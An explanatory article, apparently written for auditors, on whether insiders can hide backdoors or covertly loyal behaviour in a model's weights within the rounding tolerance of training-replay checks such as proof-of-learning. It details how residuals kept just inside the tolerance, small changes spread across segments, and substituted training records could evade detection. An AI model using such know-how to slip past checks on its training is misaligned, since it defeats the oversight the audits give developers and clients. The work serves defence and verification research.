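# Can deliberate tampering with an AI model hide inside the tolerance of a repeated training run?

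## Why does checking a training run by repeating it need a tolerance?

Training replay is a method of auditing an AI model. An independent auditor repeats the computation that the developer, or trainer, says produced the model, and compares the result with the model that the trainer delivered. An exact match is strong evidence that the trainer followed the declared recipe. But exact matches are hard to get because the graphics processors (GPUs) used for most AI training do not all round numbers in the same way, so the auditor has to accept some difference as innocent. The largest difference that the auditor accepts is the tolerance, written δ. An employee of the trainer might take advantage of it by deliberately changing the model so slightly that the change looks like rounding.

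### What a replay repeats

A neural network is a mathematical function containing a great many adjustable numbers, its weights, which fix how it turns an input into an output. ResNet-50, an image classifier, has about 23 million of them, and the smallest version of the language model GPT-2 has 117 million. Training starts from random weights and improves them in small steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of examples, measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones (the loss), and works out for every weight whether raising it a little would raise or lower that loss. The list of these sensitivities is the gradient. The program then moves all the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, write the step in the usual form:

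W(i) = W(i−1) − η · ∇L(W(i−1))

W(i) stands for the weights after step i, ∇L for the gradient of the average loss on the batch, and η for the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. In one experiment, a small image classifier trained on 50,000 pictures for 200 passes (or epochs). With batches of 128, each pass took 390 steps, for a total of 78,000. Each step depends only on the weights just before it, the batch and the settings, so an auditor who has those can compute the step again without knowing the earlier ones.

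Training also uses random numbers, for example to set the initial weights and to order the examples. A replay can reproduce these numbers because their generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed, which the trainer can record. Trainers also periodically save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that they can resume an interrupted run or go back to the best version.

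In continuous replay, an auditor uses the data, their order, the seeds and the settings to repeat the training from the initial weights to the end, without using any of the trainer's later checkpoints. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) builds a dispute procedure on this method. A client pays a trainer for a model, becomes suspicious, and asks an auditor to repeat the training. The trainer and the auditor each compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of every checkpoint and combine the hashes into a tree with a single hash at the top. If the two top hashes match, so do all the checkpoints. If they differ, the parties search down the tree by repeated halving to find the first stretch of training where their results differ, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand checkpoints. A judge with little computing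 power can then repeat only that stretch.

In segment replay, the auditor loads one of the trainer's own checkpoints, trains to the next one, and compares the result with the trainer's. This is faster than a continuous replay because segments can run in parallel, and it takes less compute if the auditor checks only a sample of them. But each replay inherits whatever is in its starting checkpoint. If the auditor accepts a difference at the end of one segment, that difference becomes part of the next segment's starting point, so later comparisons no longer show it, whereas a continuous replay would.

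### Why an insider might tamper

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe two things an insider might plant in a model. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase. A secret loyalty makes the model covertly pursue somebody's interests across many kinds of situations, without a trigger. They suggest that ordinary employees might act because of recruitment by a foreign service, ideology or personal grievance, while executives might seek power. A chief executive could use a secretly loyal model to shape policy and public debate, and senior people can often override security controls. Engineers have less authority, but they handle the data and weights directly and attract less notice. Banerjee and Aarne rate insider attacks as moderately likely, but judge that current models are not yet capable enough to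 carry a sophisticated secret loyalty. Public cases so far are cruder. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed in 2024 that it had dismissed an intern over alleged interference with the training of AI models (Rogelberg, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, 2024). In May 2025 an xAI employee made a change that directed its chatbot Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to Newsday (2025). The company said the change had bypassed its review process for prompts, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025). These cases show that developers have to consider the risk from their own staff, but neither involved a hidden goal in a trained model, since the first was alleged sabotage and the second left the weights unchanged.

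Replay can help detect only some of this tampering. If the insider slips poisoned examples into the training data and the trainer's records include them, the auditor's replay will use the same examples and reproduce the backdoor. Someone will then have to find it by inspecting the data or the model. Replay can help detect what the insider keeps out of the record, such as an unlogged change to the weights. Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoned data as the main route and worry less about direct edits to the weights, because these leave traces. But their examples of such edits are setting weights to zero and adding random noise, neither of which is aimed at a particular behaviour. They also recommend work on training runs that outsiders can repeat exactly, and note that auditors who cannot reproduce a run "may struggle to rule out foul play".

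### Why honest repetitions differ

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation with a sign, an exponent for the size and a fixed number of digits. The 16-bit format FP16 uses one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the digits. With so few digits, the numbers it can represent are far apart at the top of its range. Its largest value is 65504 and the next largest is 65472, so any result between them has to be rounded to one or the other.

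Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, show what this does to a sum of three numbers, 65504, −65504 and 1:

(65504 − 65504) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

65504 + (−65504 + 1) = 65504 − 65504 = 0

The bracket in the lower line should equal −65503, but FP16 can't represent that number, so the result rounds to −65504 and the 1 is lost. Each operation is correct under the floating-point standard, and the two lines give different results only because they group the numbers differently. Formats with more bits reduce the rounding error but don't eliminate it. The 32-bit format FP32 has 23 bits for the digits, which limits the rounding error of a single operation on ordinary values to about one part in 17 million.

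If every machine added numbers in the same order, they would all make the same errors and a replay would match. But GPUs are fast partly because they do not add in one fixed order. Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication, where every entry of the result is a long sum. A GPU splits that work among thousands of parallel threads, then combines their results. As Srivastava and colleagues explain, the split depends on the number and size of the chip's computing units, which vary between types of GPU. How long a thread waits for its data may also depend on where the data are in memory, and this can change the order in which the partial sums are combined. Memory layouts differ between GPUs too. For example, NVIDIA's A100 has 40 megabytes of second-level cache, while its successor, the H100, has 50. Even on the same chip, two runs can follow different schedules and give different numbers.

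Some of the variation comes from the chips' circuits. NVIDIA only partly documents how its Tensor Cores, the units that multiply matrices, add and round numbers internally. Badash and colleagues multiplied two lists of four numbers, chosen so that the exact answer is 0.002. An NVIDIA A100 returned 0.0020, while an L40S, another NVIDIA chip, returned 0.

Programmers can switch on settings that force a fixed order of operations, though these usually slow training down. The settings help when everyone uses the same type of GPU, but they are not enough when the types differ. Srivastava and colleagues compared training on three types of GPU with the same software version and seed and the deterministic settings on, and the results still diverged.

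A discrepancy of one part in 17 million is harmless after a single step, but each step starts from the weights that the previous one left behind. Slightly different weights give a slightly different gradient, which moves the weights a little further apart, and this repeats over tens of thousands of steps. Jia and colleagues treat the hardware's contribution as a small random term added at every step. If these terms are independent and all follow the same distribution, the entropy of the training process, a logarithmic measure of how many paths it might take, grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the number of possible paths grows exponentially. The assumption is an idealisation, since rounding errors are not independent draws from a fixed distribution. Their experiments still showed the predicted drift, as the error was negligible when they replayed one step at a time but large when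 they replayed the whole run.

This difference between repetitions that comes from hardware or software, rather than the recipe, is called nondeterminism. It makes hashes, the obvious way to compare two models, unsuitable. A hash changes completely when a single bit of its input changes, so it can only confirm a bitwise match, meaning agreement in every bit. Srivastava and colleagues point out that their own dispute procedure would always fail if they did nothing about nondeterminism, and an honest trainer would be wrongly accused. An auditor who cannot get a bitwise match has to compare the weights themselves and decide how much difference to accept.

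### Proof-of-learning

Jia and colleagues made this into a protocol. Their "prover" is the trainer and their "verifier" the auditor.

The trainer trains as usual and keeps a log containing the weights at every k-th step, the list of examples in each batch, a cryptographic signature of those examples (so that the trainer cannot substitute others later), and settings such as the learning rate. The trainer encrypts the log so that only the auditor can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a date so that a thief cannot copy it and claim to have been first. Developers save checkpoints anyway, so the main extra requirement is storage.

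1. The auditor decrypts the log and examines the starting point. Random initial weights must pass a statistical test of whether they come from the declared distribution. If training began from an existing model, that model needs a proof-of-learning of its own.
2. The auditor measures how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next, and in every epoch picks the Q segments with the largest movement, where Q depends on how much checking the auditor can afford.
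3. For each of these segments the auditor checks the examples against their signatures, loads the trainer's checkpoint W(t), and carries out k training steps with the logged batches and settings. The result is the auditor's own version of the next checkpoint, W′(t+k).
4. The auditor computes the distance d(W(t+k), W′(t+k)) and accepts the segment if it is no greater than δ. A single segment above δ fails the whole proof.

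The distance d can be Euclidean, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights. When both parties have followed the recipe honestly, d is the reproduction error, and δ has to be large enough to allow this error. The right δ depends on the hardware, network, data, settings and interval k, so Jia and colleagues have the auditor calibrate it before the check begins.

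The protocol uses segment replay with sampling, which can save a lot of computation. With 390 steps to an epoch, a checkpoint every 39 steps and Q equal to 1, the auditor repeats a tenth of the training. The auditor chooses the largest movements because honest updates tend to be small, while a forger who invents a training history has to bridge a gap somewhere between the invented checkpoints and the real final weights, and that gap should show up as a jump. This rule is sensible for catching jumps, but much less so for catching a change that somebody has deliberately kept small.

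Jia and colleagues were concerned with forgers, who want credit for training they haven't done. They propose using their protocol to settle who owns a model after a theft and to check that hired workers have done the training they were given. They therefore define a dishonest proof as one that passes the check but takes less computation than real training. By this definition, someone who uses as much computation as the original trainer counts as honest.

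The central security argument for proof-of-learning is that a forgery should take at least as much computation as the training it imitates. That doesn't protect against an insider planting a backdoor, who carries out a genuine training run at the employer's expense and would willingly use more computation. Jia and colleagues also wanted assurance that the trainer computed each step correctly. Their test establishes that, in every segment the auditor checks, the trainer's weights lie within δ of the weights that the recipe produced on the auditor's machine.

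The residual is the list of differences between the two sets of weights, and the auditor accepts any residual of length δ or less, whatever its direction. Rounding produces a residual without any aim, but an insider could make a targeted change, choosing the residual for its effect on the model's behaviour. The length also doesn't measure how the difference is spread over the network. If each of GPT-2's 117 million weights moves by one millionth, the Euclidean distance is about 0.011, the same as if one weight moves by 0.011 and the rest stay where they are. Badash and colleagues write that treating numerical discrepancies as small enough to ignore may work in many practical cases, but that nobody has shown it holds against an adversary, and a malicious provider might use nondeterminism to hide changes that are imperceptible and harmful. The remaining question is what a change within the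 tolerance could do to the model's behaviour.

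## How far apart do honest repetitions land?

The further apart two honest runs end up, the larger the tolerance has to be, and the more an insider could hide inside it. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured this gap for single training steps in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. They were studying a different kind of cheating, in which a model owner swaps the recorded training examples for others and blames the mismatch on rounding. They needed to know how much mismatch rounding causes to tell whether the mismatch from a swap would stand out.

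### The error of a single step

Suliman and colleagues trained four small models and saved the weights after every step. The models were a census-record classifier with a single hidden layer, the digit recogniser LeNet, a small transformer (the design behind today's language models) that classifies film reviews, and VGGmini, which classifies small photographs. For each step, they loaded the saved weights, repeated the step on the same batch, and measured the Euclidean distance between the result and the next saved weights. They did this ten times and kept the largest distance. This amounts to segment replay with the shortest possible segment.

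With FP32 arithmetic, the largest error in any of the four models was about 10⁻⁶, from the transformer with batches of 50 examples. LeNet's largest error with batches of 100 was about 10⁻⁸. Changing the batch size between 50 and 2,000 changed the error by at most a factor of ten. Bigger models did not always have bigger errors. The transformer's error exceeded VGGmini's, although VGGmini has nearly nine times as many weights.

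Developers often train in mixed precision, which uses 16-bit formats for part of the arithmetic to save time. One of these formats, bfloat16, covers a much wider range of sizes than FP16 but has seven bits for the digits instead of ten. The largest one-step errors in mixed precision were:

| Model | Weights | FP16 | bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census network | 1,601 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.22 × 10⁻⁴ |
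| LeNet | 61,706 | 8.96 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Transformer | 657,758 | 4.74 × 10⁻⁵ | – |
| VGGmini | 5,742,986 | 7.35 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.97 × 10⁻⁴ |

Losing three bits makes rounding eight times as coarse. The errors of LeNet and VGGmini grew about eightfold, but the census network's grew 29-fold. Even the largest error, VGGmini's 5.97 × 10⁻⁴, is small. Spread evenly over all the weights, it comes to about a quarter of a millionth each.

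All these figures are for a learning rate of 0.01. Both parties start the step from the same weights, so by the update formula the distance between their weights afterwards is roughly the learning rate times the difference between their gradients. At a learning rate of 0.1, the same difference would leave the weights ten times as far apart. An auditor therefore needs new measurements for another training run.

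On a single type of chip, the error came from auto-tuning, in which the software times several ways of running an operation and picks the fastest. The timings vary from run to run, so the software may pick a different method and add the numbers in a different order. When Suliman and colleagues switched auto-tuning off and used the same hardware and software, the error was exactly zero.

Turning off auto-tuning did not reduce the error between two types of GPU. With auto-tuning on, LeNet's error was about 10⁻⁸ when the same type of GPU repeated the step, and about 10⁻⁷ when NVIDIA's RTX 4090 repeated the work of its older V100 or vice versa. With auto-tuning off, the error between the two types rose to about 10⁻⁶. Suliman and colleagues decline to name a cause because NVIDIA's software is closed and they could not see what it was doing inside the chips. The result covers only one small network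 on two chips, but it shows that deterministic settings don't necessarily shrink the error when the hardware differs.

### From one step to a whole run

In a longer replay, each step can enlarge or shrink the errors from earlier ones. Suppose the auditor's weights differ from the trainer's by a small vector ε. After one more step on the same batch, the difference is approximately

ε′ ≈ (I − ηH) ε

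Here η is the learning rate, I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The step shrinks the difference where the loss curves gently upwards, like the bottom of a bowl, and enlarges it where the loss curves downwards, like the top of a hill. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of −1, for example, the difference grows by 1% per step. After 1,000 such steps, a difference of 10⁻⁶ would have grown about 21,000-fold, to about 0.02. Very steep upward curvature also enlarges the difference, because the step overshoots the bottom of the bowl.

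If training behaved like this throughout, distances could grow exponentially. To test whether they do, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, copied it at a chosen point, and changed the copy's weights very slightly. They then trained both versions to the end on the same batches with deterministic settings. Without the change, the two versions finished identical, so any difference at the end came from the change and how training then affected it.

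The distance between the two networks grew, but not exponentially, and Kwok and colleagues leave open what drives the growth. The size of the initial change hardly mattered, and the curves for different sizes were so close together that the researchers averaged them into one. In the most extreme case, changing a single weight at the start of training led the two networks to different solutions. Kwok and colleagues put the size of that change well below hardware noise, so rounding differences early in a run should be enough to have the same effect.

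Kwok and colleagues call two networks different solutions if the loss rises along the straight line between their weights. This rise, called a barrier, means that the networks lie in separate low-loss regions. The same small changes had much less effect once training was 0.5% complete, and after the halfway point only changes about a tenth the size of the initial weights still produced a barrier. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a similar split. A change of size 10⁻⁷ before an early turning point led to a substantial barrier later and made the two networks disagree in their outputs, while changes after that point had far less effect.

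The later phase offers less reassurance to an auditor who compares weights, because the distance between copies can still grow when there is no barrier. Kwok and colleagues took a ResNet-50 they had trained on one set of photographs and fine-tuned it on another for 20,000 steps. Near the start, they changed one of two copies by a hundred-thousandth of the size of the network's initial weights. The copies finished 39.4 apart, compared with 40.4 after a change a thousand times larger. When they made the small change a tenth of the way through the fine-tuning, the final distance was still 38.0. The barrier was zero to two decimal places in every case, so the copies were in the same low-loss region even though their weights differed a lot.

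### How large the distance between unrelated runs is

To interpret a distance of 39, an auditor using proof-of-learning compares it with a reference distance, estimated by training the same kind of model repeatedly with different random numbers. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, measured this reference distance for two image classifiers, varying only the random initial weights and the sampling of the data. The finished ResNet-20 models were on average 71.5 apart, and the ResNet-50 models 58.1.

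These distances are larger than the Euclidean length of the weight vector (the full list of a model's weights), which was 55.5 for ResNet-20 and 44.6 for ResNet-50. Two vectors of equal length that point in unrelated directions are roughly at right angles, which puts them about 1.4 times their length apart. The measured distances are about 1.3 times the length, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 80 degrees. Models that do the same task about equally well can therefore have nearly unrelated weights.

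Kwok and colleagues found distances in the same range after tiny changes. When they fine-tuned in the other direction, on the set of photographs that Fang and colleagues had used for ResNet-50, copies that had differed by a hundred-thousandth ended between 59 and 68 apart. The comparison is loose because the two groups trained their networks differently, and the weights may differ in overall size. Still, a tiny difference can apparently grow to about the distance between models that shared only their task.

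This growth can also affect behaviour. Srivastava and colleagues note that models trained on different types of GPU can have similar overall accuracy but give very different predictions on individual inputs. An auditor therefore can't conclude from equal test scores that two models are the same.

### Larger models and faulty chips

All the weight distances so far come from image classifiers and other small networks. For language models, some of the best evidence comes from research on silent data corruption, in which a defective chip returns a wrong result without any error signal. Such corruption also makes honest runs differ. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to such faults, and that Google estimated one every week or two while it trained Gemini.

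Ma and colleagues borrowed 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired each with a healthy one. Both servers in a pair trained the same 32-layer language model, similar in design to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The researchers used a compiler that fixes the order of operations and confirmed that all 15 healthy servers gave exactly the same results, so any difference within a pair was due to the faults.

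The researchers first measured the error from the faults one step at a time, copying the healthy server's weights to the faulty one after every step so that errors could not build up. The largest error on any server was 5.1% of the length of the correct gradient, and the median server's largest error was 0.8%. Then they stopped correcting the weights and let both servers train freely. The weights drifted steadily apart while the loss curves stayed almost identical, so an auditor who looked only at the loss would have missed the drift.

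The drift was about equally fast on most of the faulty servers, even though some had far more frequent and severe faults than others. One server matched its healthy partner exactly until step 450, then began to drift quickly. Ma and colleagues infer that the faults only start the divergence and that the shape of the loss surface sets its speed. This agrees with Kwok and colleagues' finding that the final distance barely depends on the size of the first change. It also makes that finding more credible for large language models, though Ma and colleagues did not vary the size of the errors in a controlled way.

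They also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, on six sets of questions. On one set, a science quiz, the faults changed the outcome on most servers, and the resulting models disagreed with the healthy server's model on 14% to 17% of the questions. Shuffling the training data differently on a healthy server produced 18.7% disagreement. Overall accuracy barely fell. But on another set, one server's loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning, and the finished model got every question wrong.

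Work from 2026 adds evidence but doesn't settle how far the weights of a large model drift. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) studied models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and reported that faults can look like harmless numerical noise and that some leave a lasting divergence in the weights. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), the size of the immediate error is a poor guide to the damage, because some large errors fade as training continues while others bias later updates. This gives an auditor reason not to treat a difference as harmless merely because it is small at the end of one segment. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), the cumulative effect of permanent chip defects is still largely unexplored.

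Kwok and colleagues also fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. Earlier and larger changes again produced higher barriers. Longer training before fine-tuning sometimes made the model more sensitive to changes, whereas it had made their image classifiers less sensitive. In the language models they fine-tuned, the distance between the weights had little or no relation to the barrier. A tolerance in weight distance may therefore be an even worse guide to behaviour in language models than in image classifiers.

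### What each kind of replay has to tolerate

In segment replay, the difference can grow only over the steps of one segment. For a single step, the measurements of Suliman and colleagues suggest a tolerance between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻³, depending on the number format and the hardware. They did not measure longer segments, but VGGmini's error in bfloat16 can be used to make a rough estimate for checkpoints 39 steps apart. If training neither enlarges nor shrinks the errors, they add up to about 0.004 if they are independent and 0.023 if they all point the same way. Amplification could make the total larger, which is why Fang and colleagues say that noise limits how far apart the checkpoints can be.

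Either figure is thousands of times smaller than the distance of 58 between unrelated ResNet-50 models, so segment replay should easily distinguish an honest segment from one that ends at an unrelated model. It offers less protection against a series of small departures, because they can add up over the whole run. A run of 78,000 steps has 2,000 such segments, and an insider who used the full tolerance of 0.023 in the same direction each time would add changes with a total length of 46. The final weights could move by more or less than that, since further training might amplify the changes or undo some of them.

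In continuous replay, the tolerance has to cover all the difference that has built up by the end of the run. If honest runs on different chips end a few tens apart, as the slightly changed copies did in Kwok and colleagues' experiments, a tolerance wide enough to pass an honest trainer would be almost wide enough to pass an unrelated model, and the auditor would learn almost nothing from comparing the final weights. Continuous replay across a full run is therefore useful mainly when the auditor can get a bitwise match. This can be done by using the same hardware and software with deterministic settings, and Ma and colleagues' experiments show that it is possible for a model with billions of weights, at least on a single server. A chip fault on either side would still break the match, and the auditor would have to find out whether a defect or a person had caused the mismatch.

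The one-step figures come from very small models. VGGmini, the largest, has about a twentieth as many weights as the smallest GPT-2 and about one 70,000th as many as the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion. The average error per weight varied across the four measured models, so their results can't simply be scaled up by size. If it were constant, the Euclidean distance would grow with the square root of the number of weights, and VGGmini's 5.97 × 10⁻⁴ would become about 0.16 for the Llama model. VGGmini's error in bfloat16 would also be 60 times the census network's, because it has about 3,600 times as many weights, but the measured error was only five times as large. The four models were also trained with plain gradient descent, while language models usually train with variants of Adam, which left networks further apart in Kwok and colleagues' tests. An auditor of a large language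 model would have to measure the honest error on that model, using its own optimiser and number format, on both types of chip.

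## How should the tolerance be set, and what has got past it?

The auditor uses the distance between two sets of weights as a statistical test of whether the trainer followed the recipe. The test can produce a false alarm, where the auditor rejects an honest step because rounding pushed the distance above δ, or a miss, where the auditor accepts a step that departed from the recipe because the distance stayed below δ. Raising δ reduces false alarms but increases misses.

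### The smallest and largest usable tolerance

Fang and colleagues proved that each kind of error puts a limit on δ. They treat the update from a given checkpoint as random, because every honest repetition rounds a little differently. The auditor accepts any update within δ of the average honest one. As δ grows from zero, the share of honest updates accepted rises smoothly from zero towards 100%, so any target share, such as 99.9%, has a smallest δ that achieves it.

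The same argument applies to dishonest updates. If they also follow a smooth probability distribution, the share that the auditor wrongly accepts rises with δ, so any limit on that share sets a maximum δ. To keep both kinds of error low, the auditor needs a δ between the smallest value that accepts enough honest steps and the largest value that rejects enough dishonest ones. If the first value is larger than the second, no δ meets both limits.

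Some made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose honest distances follow a bell curve with an average of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and a standard deviation of 0.5 × 10⁻⁴. To accept 99.9% of honest steps, the auditor needs a δ of at least 6.5 × 10⁻⁴. If dishonest distances average 10 × 10⁻⁴ with a standard deviation of 1 × 10⁻⁴, the auditor needs a δ of at most 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ to accept no more than 1% of dishonest steps, so any δ between those limits works. But if dishonest distances average 8 × 10⁻⁴ with the same standard deviation, the upper limit falls to 5.7 × 10⁻⁴ and no δ meets both requirements.

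*Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) reports an overlap of this kind in a related problem, checking whether a provider really ran a language model on the declared question. Alimoğlu ran the model three times on each of 30 questions and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. A threshold set on half the questions was tested on the other half, where it accepted 44 of 45 honest pairs of answers and rejected 104 of 105 pairs that belonged to different questions. But the two groups of distances overlapped between 0.577 and 0.651, so no threshold could have sorted every pair correctly.

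An auditor can estimate the false-alarm rate by repeating honest training many times and counting the false alarms. The auditor cannot estimate the miss rate this way, because it depends on what a dishonest trainer would do, so Fang and colleagues have to assume a distribution for dishonest updates. The assumption may be reasonable for a forger who has not done the training, since the auditor can study how far known forgeries stray from real training. It is much less reasonable for an insider who knows δ and keeps every residual just inside it. The auditor then misses every change, whichever positive δ they chose. Keeping δ secret helps only a little, because an insider can estimate the noise by running the same honest repetitions as the auditor.

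The room for such a change is also larger than the gap between δ and the noise. With millions of weights, a change chosen for its effect on behaviour will usually be almost at right angles to the rounding noise, so their lengths combine like the two short sides of a right-angled triangle. In the example above, typical noise of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and a δ of 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ leave room for a change of √(6.5² − 5²) × 10⁻⁴, or about 4.2 × 10⁻⁴. This is more than 80% of the typical noise, although δ is only 30% above it. If the auditor sets δ at three times the typical noise to be safe, the change can be 2.8 times as long as the noise.

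### Fixed and relative tolerances

Proof-of-learning uses one fixed δ for the whole run because Jia and colleagues assumed that the reproduction error follows the same distribution at every step. Fang and colleagues consider this too simple, because the error can depend on the current weights and on settings such as the learning rate. If so, a δ wide enough for the noisiest step is too wide for the others. Measurements in *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) support this view, as the differences between honest replays were typically larger early in training than later.

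A fixed δ also doesn't depend on how far the weights were supposed to move. If the trainer's and auditor's updates over a step or segment are each shorter than half of δ, their difference is shorter than δ whatever their directions, so the auditor would accept an update in the opposite direction to the correct one. Fang and colleagues showed that false ownership records can pass a fixed tolerance with a small fraction of the computation needed for training. Chang, Jiang and colleagues wrote in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership* (2024) that nobody had yet fixed this weakness in checks based on retraining.

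Fang and colleagues propose a relative tolerance, which shrinks along with the update:

‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

The double bars stand for Euclidean length, and α is a number that the auditor chooses. This rule limits the angle between the two updates as well as their distance. To find the largest angle it permits, call the shorter length a, the longer length b and the angle θ. By the law of cosines,

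‖g − g′‖² = a² + b² − 2ab · cos θ

The rule requires this to be less than α²a², which rearranges to

cos θ > ½ · [b/a + (1 − α²) · a/b]

The right-hand side is smallest, and so permits the largest angle, when the two updates are equally long. It then equals 1 − α²/2, and the limit on the angle is

θ < 2 · arcsin(α/2)

The rule allows an angle of up to 60° between the two updates for α = 1, and up to 5.7° for α = 0.1. It also limits the longer update to 1 + α times the length of the shorter one. If the auditor compared the difference with the length of the trainer's update alone, instead of the smaller of the two lengths, α = 1 would allow angles of up to 90°.

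Fang and colleagues tried α = 1 on image classifiers. With this setting, the auditor rejected both known types of forged ownership record that had passed the fixed tolerance. They also tested an honest model trained with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual. Its updates were very short, so the relative tolerance was tight and rounding noise might have caused a false alarm, but the model passed in all five runs. They do not claim the rule is optimal, and they leave open whether an adversary could get past a better one.

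Setting α = 1 gives an insider who has really done the training a lot of room, because the residual can be almost as long as the update. Suppose the weights move by a distance of 1 over a segment of 39 steps. The rough estimate of the honest error for such a segment in bfloat16 was between 0.004 and 0.023, so the rule would allow a residual over 40 times the upper estimate. An α of 0.023 would match that estimate and limit the angle to 1.3°. The auditor therefore has to calibrate α against honest noise, just like δ. The auditor can also use both tolerances and reject a segment that breaks either one, which stops the known ownership forgeries and gives an insider no more room than the fixed δ does.

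### Can a record name the wrong training data?

An insider who has trained a model on poisoned examples might list harmless ones in the record instead. The auditor would then replay the harmless examples, and the trick would work only if they produced almost the same update as the poisoned ones. Researchers have mostly studied this trick, called data forging, as a way for a company to deny having trained on private or copyrighted data.

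Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argued that training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce arbitrarily similar models. Suliman and colleagues explain that the proof covers the limit of ever larger batches drawn from the same source. Real batches are finite, so some error remains, and it may or may not be small enough to pass for rounding.

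Suliman and colleagues tested the existing methods, which look for substitutes among the other training examples. At many points in training, they replaced either a whole batch or a single example, recomputed the step, and measured how far the resulting weights were from the recorded ones. They compared this distance with the largest honest error for the same model and number format.

| Replacement | Number format | Size relative to the largest honest error |
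|---|---|---|
| Whole batch | FP32 and FP16 | at least 10,000 times |
| Whole batch | bfloat16 | about 100 times |
| One example in 2,000 | FP32 | from about 10 to nearly 100,000 times |
| One example in 100 | bfloat16 | about the same, or about 10 times |

An auditor with a well-calibrated tolerance would therefore catch anyone who replaced whole batches, but might miss someone who replaced one example in a hundred in a bfloat16 training run.

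The difference comes from averaging. A training step uses the average gradient over the batch, so if somebody replaces m of the b examples, the weights shift by

(η · m/b) · ‖difference between the average gradients of the old and new examples‖

*The Measure of Deception* (2025), a theoretical study of the same problem, likewise treats replacing a whole batch as the case m = b. In the experiments η was 0.01, so for one example in a batch of 100 the difference in gradients is multiplied by 10⁻⁴. LeNet's honest error in FP32 was about 10⁻⁸, so a substitution would stay below it only if the two examples' gradients agreed to within about 10⁻⁴. Its largest error in bfloat16 was 6.6 × 10⁻⁵, which would allow the gradients to differ by 0.66. Substitution is therefore much easier with coarser arithmetic, and also with larger batches, because each example counts for less.

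Suliman and colleagues also found that the error depended on how well the model had learned the example. When the loss on an example is low, its gradient is small, so another well-learned example can replace it with little effect. When the loss was high, as it often is early in training, the methods could not find a close substitute. The error did not clearly depend on how similar the two pictures looked.

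This is somewhat reassuring about poisoned data, although Suliman and colleagues did not test any. A poisoned example presumably has a high loss until the model has learned what the insider wants, so its gradient would be large, and the substitution easiest to detect, at the steps where the poison has most effect. Each example comes up once per epoch, so in a run of 200 epochs the insider would need 200 substitutions to pass. If the auditor replays every step, a single poor match would expose the false record.

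A false batch with exactly the same gradient as the real one would be more worrying, because the two updates would then differ only by rounding noise. Suliman and colleagues proved that no such batch exists for fully connected networks (the simplest type, in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next) when the batch contains one example. For larger batches, they proved that infinitely many matching batches exist if the first layer is small enough compared with the batch. They constructed some for small networks, with errors of only about 10⁻⁷. But their method can produce pixel values outside the range an image file allows, so an auditor who checks that the recorded examples are valid images could reject these batches. Suliman and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that finding a valid match is computationally infeasible.

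### Should an auditor demand zero error?

Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023) take a much stricter view of the tolerance in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. As Suliman and colleagues describe their position, δ should be zero, because an auditor who has the seeds, the original software and the original hardware is repeating a fully determined computation, so any error must be a sign of foul play.

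Baluta and colleagues also found conditions under which forging a given step is provably impossible, meaning no other data could have produced it. An auditor can check these conditions efficiently on a real checkpoint, and they held at all the checkpoints the team sampled. Baluta has presented the test as a way for courts to settle disputes over whether a company trained on an artist's work.

Suliman and colleagues reply that the original hardware is often unavailable. In their example, an auditor measures an honest error of 10⁻⁸ on an RTX 4090 and adopts that as δ. If an honest trainer used a V100, the error between the two chips would be 10 to 100 times larger, depending on the settings, and the auditor would wrongly reject the model. An auditor who worries about such cases will set δ above any error measured so far, which may let through false data that a tighter tolerance would have caught.

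Their own measurements support part of each position. With auto-tuning off, the error was zero on one type of GPU but not between two types. The proof of unforgeability concerns exact equality, so it does not rule out a false batch whose update falls within a positive tolerance δ. Suliman and colleagues accept that high-stakes uses such as medical models may require zero error. The disagreement is mainly about how often an auditor can obtain the trainer's hardware and software.

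### Targeted changes that passed a fixed tolerance

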